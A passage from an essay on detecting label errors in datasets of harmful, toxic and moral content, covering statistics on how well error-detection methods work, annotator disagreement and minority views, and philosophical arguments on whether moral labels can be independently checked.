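| Anthropic Red-Team | How harmful a whole conversation is | 12.4% |

The two highest rates partly reflect how the researchers prepared the data. They split each Harmless pair and labelled one conversation harmless and the other harmful, even if both were harmful. When they kept the pairs together, the method flagged only 5.4%. They also cut the Red-Team conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole conversation. In one flagged exchange, labelled harmful, a person asks for help with a plan and the chatbot asks what kind of help.

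### Who confirmed the flags?

For the toxicity labels, in-house annotators reviewed 1,000 flagged comments and 1,000 random unflagged ones. They rejected 415 of the flagged labels and 189 of the others. Zhu and colleagues divide 415 by the total of 604 and report that the method detected 68.7% of the errors. But flagged comments made up half of this sample and only 4.82% of the dataset. Scaled to the whole dataset, the same review implies

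errors with a flag = 4.82% × 0.415 ≈ 2.0% of comments,

errors without a flag = 95.18% × 0.189 ≈ 18.0% of comments,

recall = 2.0 ÷ (2.0 + 18.0) ≈ 10%.

By these annotators' standard, a fifth of the toxicity labels are wrong, and the method found a tenth of the wrong ones with a precision of 41.5%. It flagged 1,000 labels and proposed changing 903 of them from "non-toxic" to "toxic". The annotators agreed with 38% of those changes and 75% of the changes in the other direction. Since there are only two labels, accepting every proposal would have corrected 415 labels and made 585 correct labels wrong.

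A second check gave a much better result. An annotator labelled 200 random comments after reading explanations by ChatGPT. Judged against those labels, the method's changes raised the share of correct labels from 91.0% to 95.3%. That is a gain of eight or nine comments, about as many as the method would flag in a sample of 200, so nearly all its changes must have matched the annotator's labels. The explanations probably influenced the annotator, and the sample is very small.

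Neither check tests exactly what the label records. The collection gives the share of raters who called each comment toxic, and Zhu and colleagues labelled a comment toxic if that share was at least 30%. A comment that three in ten raters called toxic is therefore correctly labelled toxic, even though a new annotator will most likely call it non-toxic. If only two in ten called it toxic, the correct label is non-toxic, and a new annotator who disagrees may just share the minority's view.

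### What a flag can mean here

When a method correctly flags a photograph's label, somebody has usually overlooked something or used the wrong name. A correct flag on a label of harm or offence can mean at least five things, illustrated here with invented examples.

| Reason for the flag | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A misclick | A rater marks "Lovely photos, thank you" as toxic. | Asking the same rater again |
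| A misread rule | The rule is about the chatbot's reply, but a rater marks a polite refusal as harmful because the question was vile. | Going through the instructions with the rater |
| A missed fact or slur | A rater passes "Go back to the camp", not knowing that the person addressed grew up in a refugee camp. | Learning the fact |
| A minority view | Most raters find a joke about fasting harmless, but raters who fast find it insulting. | Deciding whose reaction the label should record |
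| A rule that does not decide the case | The rule forbids insulting a person, and a comment insults "whoever designed this junction". | Changing the rule |

The first three are ordinary errors that the rater would probably admit. A minority view is an error only if the label is supposed to record what most people think. In the last case, the rule is incomplete, so neither answer is wrong until somebody completes it.

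The labels that Zhu and colleagues present as mistakes are of several kinds. An annotator marked a reply about reducing inequality through taxes and minimum wages as unsafe, which looks like a mistake. Another reply, also marked unsafe, gives several false reasons why vaccines might cause autism, followed by an admission that there is no evidence for it. The method changed that label to "safe", but the human label was probably right. Similar wording in harmless conversations may explain the change.

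People who use a dataset can misread its labelling rule too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that the "chosen" reply in SafeRLHF is the safer of two, but not necessarily safe. The language model GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the chosen replies as unsafe. It classified 87.2% of the "rejected" replies as safe in a similar Anthropic dataset, where people had often rejected a reply for being less helpful. Anyone who reads "chosen" as "safe" would count over 35,000 label errors in SafeRLHF, although the annotators may have compared the replies correctly.

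Rules also differ between datasets. BeaverTails counts a refusal to answer a harmful question as safe, but many other datasets also take the question itself into account. *CourtGuard* (2026) found that this difference makes labels flip when someone applies a different policy. BeaverTails' annotators agreed with one another on only 81.68% of the safety labels. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) notes that researchers, laws and online platforms all define hate speech differently.

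Annotators also often lack the facts they need to judge a comment. For *Digital Guardians* (2025), four people who knew the guidelines relabelled 91 reader comments from German newspapers. Individually, they disagreed with between 16 and 26 of the dataset's labels, but all four rejected the same label in only five cases. The estimated error rate could therefore be 5% or 29%, depending on whether all four must agree or one annotator is enough. Each also marked between 18 and 45 comments as impossible to judge without more context. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) relabelled posts using the user's other posts as context. Three language models had matched only 36% to 46% of the original hate-speech labels, and they did better on the new ones.

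### Hate speech and moral categories

HateXplain is a set of social media posts that people labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The classifier in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) disagreed with 597 of 1,922 test labels. Two language researchers, who knew that these labels were disputed, reviewed the posts and found 335 of the labels problematic, a precision of 56%. They reviewed no other posts, so the recall is unknown. Some of the posts labelled normal contained derogatory language about a group, which suggests a plain mistake. Others were on the border between hateful and offensive, where it is less clear that the label was wrong.

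*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on that border. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that justified their label, so the researchers could check whether people who chose different labels had noticed different things. For each pair of annotators who disagreed, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had. This score was above 0.5 for 58% of the pairs, and many pairs had highlighted exactly the same words.

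These annotators probably saw the same insult and disagreed about how serious it was. This is good evidence that they read the text carefully, but weaker evidence that they understood the labelling rule, because two people can highlight the same slur even if one of them misunderstands where "offensive" ends and "hate speech" begins.

In *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025), Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues tried to find labelling errors without treating every unusual opinion as an error. They call a label reasonable if someone who would have chosen differently can still accept some reasoning that leads to it. Their test shows a language model a text with its label, among other labelled examples, and then asks the model to label that text. If the model gives a different label, even though it could have copied the one it was shown, the method flags the original and proposes the model's label as a replacement.

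Chochlakis and colleagues ran the test on two collections of emotion labels, on Reddit comments labelled with moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, and on sentences containing slurs that some LGBTQ people use about themselves. Six of their colleagues, all male student researchers in their twenties, then judged a sample of the emotion labels. GPT-4 and GPT-4o tended to reject the labels that these judges found unreasonable, but two weaker models did not clearly do so. The reported human check did not cover the moral labels. On the sentences containing slurs, the models did better with labels that assumed the speaker was an outsider than with labels that assumed the speaker belonged to the group. Chochlakis and colleagues urge great caution in sensitive uses.

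The models also flagged combined labels as errors more often than individual annotators' labels. Combining labels can produce a label that no annotator chose. If three annotators label a comment "care", "loyalty" and "authority", no label has a majority, so the combined label is "none". Replacing the flagged emotion labels improved the classifiers trained on them by only 0.001 and 0.003 on a score from 0 to 1.

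### Is there one true label?

Every detection method in the earlier sections assumes that each example has one true label. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty called this a myth and argued that disagreement among annotators shows which examples are unclear. In 2022 Barbara Plank proposed the name "human label variation" for disagreement with good reasons on both sides, to distinguish it from noise. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes this view as increasingly common for subjective tasks, and cites work on German hate speech in which agreement stayed low even with detailed guidelines. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), in which people and language models judged scenarios from an ethics benchmark, also treats disagreement as meaningful and warns that majority labels can hide minority perspectives.

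One argument for this view is that the disagreements follow a pattern, whereas slips would be spread about equally across raters. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites a similar contrast between annotators who had lived through what the texts described and graduate students who had not. To study such differences, Aroyo and other researchers released DICES in 2023, a set of chatbot conversations that large and varied groups of people rated for safety. It records each rating with details such as the rater's age, gender and ethnicity.

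However, a pattern in the ratings does not make them all equally good. Someone who finds a dialect toxic because of a prejudice against its speakers has arguably made a systematic error, like someone who labels every pet ferret a black-footed ferret. Sap and colleagues use the word "bias" in their study's title to describe how raters' beliefs affect detection, but their result does not establish which raters, if any, are right.

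Researchers who defend disagreement among annotators also accept that some of it is error. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, including Plank, tried to separate error from legitimate disagreement in *VariErr NLI* (2024), using a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explained each label and then judged whether the explanations, their own and other people's, supported the labels. A label given for an invalid reason counts as an error, even if it is popular. GPT-4 was the best automatic detector of such errors but did worse than people. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) similarly counts slips and misunderstood instructions as errors and treats subjectivity as a separate source of disagreement.

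*ToxiREX* (2026) applied this kind of review to toxic comments. Annotators sorted their own disagreements into errors, subjective differences and answers that could both be right. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Error was the main explanation in 2% to 21% of cases. Most remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because the annotators had understood the comment differently. The sorting relied on the annotators' own judgement, so it could not reveal a mistake that none of them recognised.

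### When a minority's ratings look like errors

Suppose that ten people rate each of 1,000 similar remarks. Three of the ten belong to one group and find every such remark offensive, while the other seven find none of them offensive. The majority label is "inoffensive" for all 1,000 remarks, and a model trained on it will learn to give "offensive" a probability close to zero. If someone then uses the model to look for errors among the 10,000 individual ratings, it will flag 3,000, all from the same group. Whether the flags are right depends on what the label is for:

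| What the label should record | True label | Precision of the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most raters find the remark offensive | Inoffensive | 100% |
| Whether at least 30% of raters do | Offensive | 0% |
| Whether members of the group do | Offensive | 0% |

Under the second and third definitions, the wrong ratings are the 7,000 that the model accepts. The data are the same in all three rows, so no improvement to the model could show which row applies.

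The harm can also affect which raters a project keeps. If such remarks make up a tenth of the dataset and everyone agrees about the rest, only members of the group ever disagree with the majority, and they do so 10% of the time. A project that dismisses the raters rated least reliable would then dismiss the whole group. Chochlakis and colleagues warn that methods that give each annotator a reliability score can penalise a viewpoint that is unusual but consistent.

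With smaller panels, the label also depends on who happened to be available. If five raters are drawn at random from a large population with the same 30–70 split, at least three of them will call the remark offensive in 16% of cases. A model that pools similar remarks will flag exactly those cases as errors.

Real classifiers also tend to predict the majority label. On the disputed HateXplain posts, all three models in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* did so about 70% of the time.

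### Modelling raters separately

One way to avoid this is to predict each rater's label. Aida Davani and colleagues did so in 2022 with a network that processes the text once and then has a separate output for each rater. In the same year, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues added information about raters, including demographic details, so that a developer can choose a "jury" of simulated raters and see how it would vote. The developer has to decide openly who sits on the jury, whereas a majority label depends on which raters happened to be recruited.

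Error detection changes too, because the program can compare a rating with that rater's usual ratings. In the example with 1,000 remarks, none of the group's 3,000 ratings would stand out, but a member's mistaken click on "inoffensive" would.

Such a model needs many ratings from each annotator, and most crowd workers provide few. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree and pools their ratings. It reports agreement scores of 0.46 for HateXplain and 0.27 for a collection of emotion labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When agreement is that low, combining the ratings into a single label discards a lot of the information in them.

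*Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) groups posts by whom they target, such as young adults or seniors, and applies confident learning to each group separately, in case annotators make different errors about each one. To test the method, the researchers used a hate-speech score from earlier work as the standard for the true label. That score is built from eight aspects, such as whether a post humiliates someone or incites violence. It is probably less vague than a direct question about hate speech, but it still comes from people's ratings.

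All these methods miss errors that raters make consistently. If one rater, or a whole group, misreads the rule in the same way every time, the misreading looks exactly like a point of view, so a model of that rater will reproduce it without flagging it.

### Keeping only the cases people agree on

The ETHICS dataset avoids most disagreement by leaving it out. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, collected more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote most of them, with instructions to avoid divisive subjects such as mercy killing, and other workers then labelled them again. The rule for keeping an example depended on its type:

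| Type of example | Rule for keeping it |
|---|---|
| Justice, duties, short everyday scenarios | At least 4 of 5 workers agree |
| Virtues | All 3 workers agree |
| Well-being (which of two events is more pleasant) | A majority of 7 workers agrees with the ranking |
| Long everyday scenarios from Reddit | At least 100 votes, 95% of them for one verdict |

Requiring agreement removes random errors but not misconceptions that the workers share. The four-of-five rule also lets in contested cases, since a question that divides people evenly will still get at least four matching answers from five workers 37.5% of the time. The Reddit rule is much stricter, but the votes are not independent, because readers can see the comments they are voting on.

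RoBERTa-large, a model of the time, correctly answered 90.4% of the ordinary test questions about everyday morality. Because of the filtering, these were questions on which a group of mostly Western English speakers largely agreed, so the score measures how often the model predicted their verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the task similarly, as predicting widespread moral judgements. The score is no evidence of accuracy on the cases they removed, and nobody can measure that accuracy because they did not keep the raw data.

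To test for cultural differences, Hendrycks and colleagues had ten workers from India relabel each short everyday scenario in the test set. The workers' majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. But the test included only scenarios that had already passed the first filter, so it is weak evidence of how often the two groups would agree on moral questions in general.

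Hendrycks and colleagues also built a harder version of the test, using a method that closely resembles a search for label errors. They took held-out predictions from two small language models and kept the examples with the highest loss. Selecting examples this way concentrates wrong labels, as it did among the ImageNet photographs that every classifier missed. The ordinary test set went through an additional round of checks for agreement. The best model's average score fell from 71.0% on the ordinary test to 47.9% on the hard one, and wrong or contested labels may account for part of the drop.

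Hendrycks and colleagues kept about 1,000 contested scenarios from Reddit, in which each side received between 40% and 60% of the votes. They used these to test whether a model's uncertainty indicates that people disagree. Given one contested and one clear scenario, three models of the time were less certain about the contested one in only 56% to 69% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

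## Is there a reason why moral labels could not be independently checked?

Hendrycks and colleagues checked their moral labels by asking more people for moral judgements. So did nearly everyone else who reviewed labels of harm or offence, whereas a pathologist can use a stain and an annotator can sometimes trace a photograph. A sceptic might argue that moral labels can never have a check of that kind:

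1. A correction is confirmed only by a check that does not share the label's sources of error.
2. Every check on a moral label is itself a moral judgement, or depends on one for its calibration.
3. Moral judgements share sources of error.

So nobody can confirm a correction of a moral label.

According to the sceptic, a reviewer who changes "acceptable" to "cruel" may have improved the dataset by correcting a false label, but nobody could ever confirm it. The argument combines ideas from several philosophers who were not writing about datasets.

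### Telescopes, experts and a burning cat

*Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (Robert Cummins, 1998) discusses intuitions, the immediate judgements that philosophers make about real or imagined cases. Philosophers build theories to fit these judgements, as scientists build theories to fit observations. But scientists can calibrate their instruments. When Galileo's opponents suspected that his telescope had produced the mountains he saw on the moon, the right response was to point it at objects of known size, shape and distance and check for distortion.

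Calibrating intuitions this way requires an independent list of correct answers. Experts' intuitions cannot supply it, because nobody has calibrated those either, and cases on which everyone already agrees would not test the intuitions. Irikefe reports in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* that Cummins thought only a complete theory of the subject could supply the answers, and anyone with such a theory would not need intuitions. Cummins concluded that intuition is "epistemologically useless, since it can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

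Sarah McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, raised a similar problem about people. Moral realism is the view that moral claims report facts and that some of them are true. If there are such facts, some people should be better at finding them, and others should be able to take their word for it. Yet taking an expert's word that eating meat is permissible seems odd, while taking an expert's word that Tartu is in Estonia does not. This is possibly because moral experts have no track record that outsiders can check. Anyone can compare a forecaster's predictions with the weather, but counting an ethicist's past successes requires already knowing which verdicts were right.

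The oddness of deferring to someone on a moral question is weak evidence that moral labels could not be independently checked. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the oddness differently. In the cases that seem odd, the supposed expert is only the asker's equal, knowing no more of the relevant facts and thinking no more clearly. McGrath (2023) also accepts that moral deference is sometimes appropriate, but that does not solve the problem of the missing track record.

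Independent checking is hardest in subjects where only experts can recognise experts, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls cognitive islands in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. Most people cannot judge a result in particle physics, but they can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build reactors rely on particle physics. Morality may lack such a link, because no other field seems to depend on its results. People with poor moral judgement will then tend to choose advisers who share their faults and reinforce them. A labelling project that selects reviewers for agreeing with its own staff runs the same risk.

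Gilbert Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977) offers a reason why the track record might be missing. In the first of his two examples, as given in teaching notes from Harvard (2022), a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "That's a proton." In the second, someone turns a corner, sees young people set a cat on fire, and thinks, "That's wrong." Explaining the physicist's thought requires assuming that a proton was there, but Harman argued that the observer's psychology and upbringing are enough to explain the second thought.

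If Harman is right, the observer would have the same thought whether or not the act was wrong, and so would everyone with a similar upbringing. Their agreement would then be no evidence that the act was wrong, just as a hundred "horned viper" labels are no evidence of which species the snakes are if annotators use that name for both.

### How much independence does a correction need?

None of the checks in medicine or logic is completely independent of the label it tests. For example, the cytokeratin stain and the standard stain both miss a tumour that lies between the slices of a lymph node. If any shared source of error disqualified a check, nobody could confirm those labels either. The sceptic's first premise is plausible only if it means that a check must not share too many of the label's sources of error. So the sceptic has to show that moral judgements share most of their sources of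 error, not just some.

Whether reviewers share the annotators' errors also matters. Suppose annotators label 1,000 remarks "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and get 10% of them wrong. Two reviewers, each also wrong about 10% of the time, then judge every remark, and a label changes only if both reject it. The table shows what happens if some errors have a shared cause and the rest are independent.

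| Errors with a shared cause | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels changed | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 9 | 19 |
| Half, shared by annotators and reviewers | 45 | 2 | 55 |
| All, shared by annotators and reviewers | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Half, shared by the two reviewers only | 85 | 47 | 15 |
| All, shared by the two reviewers only | 90 | 90 | 10 |

A prejudice shared by all annotators and reviewers leaves wrong labels in place because nobody objects to them, but it does not produce false corrections. When annotators and reviewers share half their errors, more than half of the wrong labels survive, but 45 of the 47 changes are right. False corrections come mostly from mistakes that the reviewers share with each other but not with the annotators. Chochlakis and colleagues took this risk when they chose six judges with such similar backgrounds.

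Shared sources of error are therefore a better reason to doubt the labels that reviewers keep than the ones they change. However, the table assumes that everyone is right about 90% of the remarks. If everyone were wrong about 90% of them, in the same pattern, their verdicts would look identical. Collecting more verdicts cannot rule this out, so the sceptic can still claim that there is no other evidence to use.

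### Do moral facts have effects that people can study?

Several naturalist realists deny that claim. They hold that moral properties are part of the natural world and have effects that people can study like any others. Nicholas Sturgeon's *Moral Explanations* (1985) answers Harman with a test, quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009): if an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have been the same even if the assumption had been false. Sturgeon argued that Hitler would not have ordered the killing of millions of people if he had not been morally depraved, so by this test his depravity is relevant to explaining what he did.

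The burning cat example passes the same test. For the act not to be wrong, something else about it would have to be different. Perhaps the cat was already dead and the young people were cremating it. An observer who could see that would probably not have thought, "That's wrong."

Harman's supporters can object that this changes too much. If the act had been exactly the same and only its wrongness had been missing, they can say, the observer seems likely to have thought the same thing. Peped's *Summary* of the debate gives Sturgeon's reply that the physicist is no better off. If her theory were badly mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still have thought that she saw a proton.

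This makes ethics and physics equal on one test, but physicists can also test their theory of vapour trails with other instruments. In *Moral facts and best explanations*, Brian Leiter (2001) objects that moral facts must figure in the best explanation of what happens, and that nobody has shown that they do. A historian could explain Hitler's orders by his hatreds and beliefs without mentioning depravity. A naturalist would reply that his depravity consisted of such traits, so the historian has described it without using the word.

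Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, proposed a more specific effect. He imagines Lonnie, a traveller who is dehydrated without knowing it and wants milk. If Lonnie knew all the facts, he would want his dehydrated self to drink water instead, so water is good for him whatever he thinks. He gets some evidence of this when he feels worse after drinking the milk. Railton treats moral rightness as the equivalent for a society, namely what would be rational if everybody's interests counted equally and people were fully informed. Similarly, a society that heavily discounts one group's interests tends towards dissatisfaction and unrest.

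In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd identifies goodness with a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship, health and cooperation, and that tend to support one another. On this view, people find out what belongs in the cluster by observing how they and others live, and social changes work a little like experiments. For instance, nobody could learn how much people value making art until people in some societies had enough leisure to make it.

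### Who decides which effects count?

Unrest is an unreliable sign of injustice. Slave owners may rebel when a government frees their slaves, and animals never organise a revolt however badly people treat them. Railton claims only that injustice tends to cause unrest, and his definition rules out the slave owners' complaint because it counts everyone's interests equally. But the idea that everyone's interests count equally is itself a moral claim. Someone who thinks a murderer's interests should count for less than the victim's will reject the definition, and no record of unrest could prove that person wrong. Boyd accepts that how people interpret social experiments depends partly on the moral understanding they already have.

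Naturalists therefore need a moral judgement to decide what to measure, but the measurements need not share the labels' errors. Suppose annotators label a supervisor's joke about an apprentice's stammer "harmless" because none of them knows anyone who stammers. A study then finds that apprentices speak up much less at work for weeks after such jokes. Somebody had to judge that speaking up less counts as harm, but the researchers could count how often the apprentices spoke without judging the joke, so the annotators' ignorance about stammering could not have distorted the count.

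A check can therefore depend on a moral judgement and still be fairly independent of the label, which leaves a gap in the sceptic's argument. The logic solver also exposed errors even though it relied on conventions people had chosen. But the study of apprentices could not show that silence is the right thing to measure, and some moral labels may describe acts that have no effects to measure. Secretly breaking a promise to a friend who has died, for example, may affect nobody's life, yet many people would call it wrong.

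### Can anyone certify perception?

Another reply is that the sceptic asks more of moral judgement than of the senses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the philosopher William Alston argued that the simplest way to show that perception is reliable is to take a sample of perceptual beliefs and count how many are true. But finding out which ones are true means looking again or using another sense. In *Religious Experience and Religious Knowledge*, Alston argued that it is a double standard to demand outside validation of religious experience when perception has none. One could defend moral judgement the same way.

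Irikefe uses this reply against Cummins. An ophthalmologist who tests a patient's eyesight with a chart relies on her own eyesight. Somebody may have tested her eyesight too, but the chain has to end with someone whose eyesight nobody has tested. So by the standard Cummins sets for intuitions, nobody has ever calibrated anyone's vision.

That is a good objection to Cummins, but not to the argument about labels. A check is independent if its errors have different causes from those of the thing it checks, and nobody has to certify it first. The senses often meet this condition. A stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, because water bends light but doesn't distort touch. Brian Weatherson, whom Irikefe quotes, points out that perception divides into kinds that can check one another, and that it is hard to see how to divide intuitions similarly. Irikefe answers that touch is as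 uncalibrated as sight. This is true, but we can still use one to find errors in the other.

An instrument can also be calibrated on only part of the subject it is used to study. Galileo could test his telescope on towers but not on the mountains of the moon, so anyone who trusted it had to assume it worked the same way at both distances. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues call this extrapolation in *Intuition & Calibration*. It requires some cases with known answers and an explanation of why the instrument should also work on others. They found no good way to do this for intuitions at present, but did not rule one out.

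Irikefe thinks there is a way to check moral labels. People could start from easy everyday verdicts, such as that some act was cruel, and extend their trust to unfamiliar cases that could easily occur in real life, because they use the same ability to judge both. Most comments and conversations in harm datasets are at least that realistic. As evidence that such verdicts can be reliable, Irikefe cites a study in 23 countries, in which roughly 70% to 90% of people agreed that a character who was right only by luck did not know the fact in question. But that study was about knowledge, not morality, and agreement between countries shows only that local culture did not produce the answer. A cause of error common to all people would have led to the same agreement.

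### How people calibrated thermometers

Temperature is a harder case for the sceptic, because nobody could look up correct temperatures when thermometers were new. As Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on each thermometer and divided the distance between them evenly. Thermometers with different liquids then gave different readings between those points. According to notes on the book from NYU, when a mercury thermometer showed 50 degrees, an alcohol one showed 44 and a water one 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly, people needed to know the real temperature, which required a thermometer they could already trust.

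In the nineteenth century, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the real temperature. He varied how thermometers of the same kind were built, for example by using different glass, and checked whether they still agreed with one another. If two mercury thermometers gave different readings in the same bath, they could not both be right. Air thermometers were more consistent than the other kinds. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that this was not a final proof, since one could always vary something else. Chang calls the process epistemic iteration. People start from beliefs they already accept, use them to build a better standard, and then use that standard to correct the beliefs.

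Moral judgement has some of the same resources. Cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as the burning cat, can serve as fixed points. Philosophers also use a method called reflective equilibrium to correct principles and verdicts in stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes how people start with judgements they made in good conditions, look for general principles that fit them, and revise whichever seems less secure when the two conflict.

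Regnault's test can also be applied to moral labels, by asking the same people again or changing the order of the cases and seeing whether the verdicts change. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reviews experiments of this kind and finds some, though not strong, evidence that the order of the cases and a passing feeling of disgust affect what people say. The doctors who graded retina photographs were inconsistent too. But consistency is not enough to show that verdicts are right, since a judge who always rules against foreigners would pass the test.

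Moral judgement lacks an instrument that works regardless of what people believe. Mercury expands in a warm room whether or not the physicist thinks the room is warm. People can also use temperature to predict other things they can measure, such as the pressure of a gas in a closed container, so a bad thermometer eventually leads to predictions that fail. If Railton and Boyd are right, people can use wrongness to make predictions too, but these are much vaguer, such as unrest at some point, in some form, and so are hard to use for calibration.

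### Do moral judges make the same mistakes?

The entry *Moral Skepticism* (2014) lists familiar grounds for distrusting moral views, which often seem to reflect private interest, cultural practice or biology rather than independent facts. These are plausible sources of error, but interests and cultural practices differ from person to person. Landlords and tenants, for example, have opposite interests in a dispute about an eviction, so if both groups call it unfair, self-interest can't explain both verdicts. The same reasoning applies to cultural practice when people from different cultures agree. Some of the best evidence that moral judgements go wrong therefore also suggests that different people make different errors.

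Interest distorts factual judgements as well as moral ones. Irikefe describes a survey by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, who showed almost 700 American adults a photograph of a half-empty space at Donald Trump's inauguration and one of a full space at Barack Obama's, and asked which crowd was larger. Of those who had voted for Trump, 15% chose the half-empty one, compared with 3% of people who had not voted. A survey of only Trump voters would have overestimated the doubt about the answer more than a survey of people from several political camps.

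All human judges share the same biology, even when their cultures and interests differ. Evolution probably made people care more about their relatives and neighbours than about distant strangers, and more about mammals than about fish. If any of these tendencies is a mistake, recruiting annotators from more countries will not reveal it. The sceptic's premise about shared errors is therefore most plausible for labels about animals or distant people, and least plausible for disputes in which the judges' interests and cultures conflict.

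Recruiting different kinds of judges makes them agree less often. Simon Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, discusses an argument by John Doris, Stephen Stich, Alexandra Plakias and colleagues that starts from such disagreements. Realists usually attribute moral disagreement to other factors, such as ignorance of the facts or self-interest. Doris and colleagues claim that these explanations fail for some differences between cultures, which they count as evidence against moral realism. If they are right, a verdict that changes with the judge's culture may not be an error.

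However, some apparent differences between cultures come from how the questions are worded. In a study of what names refer to, 56.5% of Western participants gave one answer, compared with 31.5% of Chinese participants. Later researchers noticed that Chinese and Japanese versions of such questions used ambiguous phrases. When they varied the wording in Japanese, the answers changed significantly. Anyone who compares moral labels across languages has to rule out this effect first.

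McGrath argues that when careful judges still disagree about a moral controversy, neither side has reason to think itself less likely to be wrong. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* replies that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality do have such reason today. For example, if one side has been reasoning from false beliefs about the people concerned, someone can show this without first settling the moral question.

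### What would make a moral label wrong?

The strength of the sceptic's argument depends on what would count as an error in a moral label, and philosophers disagree about that. Suppose a dataset labels the joke about the apprentice's stammer "acceptable".

| View | The label is wrong if | Check that the view accepts | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, with measurable effects | the joke has the effects that make an act unacceptable | A study of what such jokes do to people | A mistake about which effects matter |
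| Realism, without measurable effects | the joke is unacceptable, whatever anyone thinks | Verdicts from judges with different cultures and interests | A mistake common to all of them |
| Relativism | the joke breaks the group's own standards | A study of those standards | The choice of an unsuitable group |
| Verdict after reflection | the annotator would reject the label after informed reflection | Asking again, with more facts and similar cases | Faults that limited reflection leaves in place |
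| Simple non-cognitivism | there is no such fact, only disagreement | None for the verdict itself | Not applicable |

Relativists hold that moral facts exist but depend on the social group, a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* lists among the explanations of moral disagreement. On this view, a social scientist could check a label against the group's standards without sharing them, and could find that most of the group is wrong. For example, staff at a workplace that condemns mocking people for things they cannot change may label a joke about a stammer acceptable because they have failed to notice that a stammer is one of those things. But if their standards really do allow such jokes, the label is correct, even if those standards are prejudiced and outsiders find the jokes cruel.

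If the true label is what the annotator would choose after reflection, the natural way to check a label is to help the annotator reflect. Someone could explain what stammering is like, let the annotator hear from the apprentice, and ask whether a joke about a limp would also be acceptable. The new verdict comes from the same person, but it is less likely to result from ignorance or haste. Other people's verdicts count as evidence only if reflection would lead them to the same verdict as the annotator. Christine Korsgaard thinks reflection would produce this agreement on some questions, because anyone who acts is committed to certain principles. Others think people could reflect perfectly and still disagree, in which case one remark can have different true labels for different annotators.

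The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* defines non-cognitivists as those who think that people making moral claims are not trying to report facts. In the simplest version of this view, "acceptable" expresses an attitude towards the joke, and calling the label wrong only expresses a different attitude. A reviewer can still show that the annotator clicked the wrong button or misheard the joke. Many non-cognitivists also want to speak of moral mistakes, by which they may mean attitudes formed in a way they disapprove of, such as out of spite.

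Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to report facts, but think none of these claims is true. On their view, every use of the label "wrong" is a label error, and replacing it with another moral label would not correct the error.

Relativists and naturalists both reject the sceptic's claim that only moral judgements can check a moral label. The claim is most convincing for realists who think moral facts have no effects and do not depend on what anyone believes or would believe. These realists can only compare judgements, so they have the most reason to look for judges who are unlikely to be wrong for the same reasons.

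## Which checks on moral labels exist, and what does each confirm?

A reviewer can check a flagged moral label in several ways that most philosophers would accept, even though they disagree about what would make such a label wrong. Two invented cases show how much these checks can confirm. In one, a couple have their cat declawed to protect a new sofa, and annotators label this "not cruel". In the other, a dying woman asks her doctor whether she will live to see her grandson's wedding in June. The doctor knows she has a few weeks at most but says "I think you will", and annotators label the lie "acceptable". Suppose a model flags both labels.

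### The facts behind the label

The reviewer can ask the annotators why they chose a label and then look up whatever they assumed. In the case of the cat, the annotators thought declawing was like trimming nails. But a cat's claw grows out of the last bone of the toe, and the surgeon amputates that bone from each toe, which means ten amputations for the front paws alone. The reviewer can confirm this in any textbook of veterinary anatomy. This check is independent of the annotators' mistake, because the mistake cannot have affected the textbook.

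This removes the annotators' reason for the label, but the label could still be right for another reason, for example if the couple would otherwise have taken the cat to a shelter. To call the amputation cruel, the reviewer needs a standard, such as that it is cruel to cause an animal serious pain for a minor convenience. If the project's guidelines contain one, the reviewer can apply it. Otherwise the reviewer can only give people the facts and ask them to judge again.

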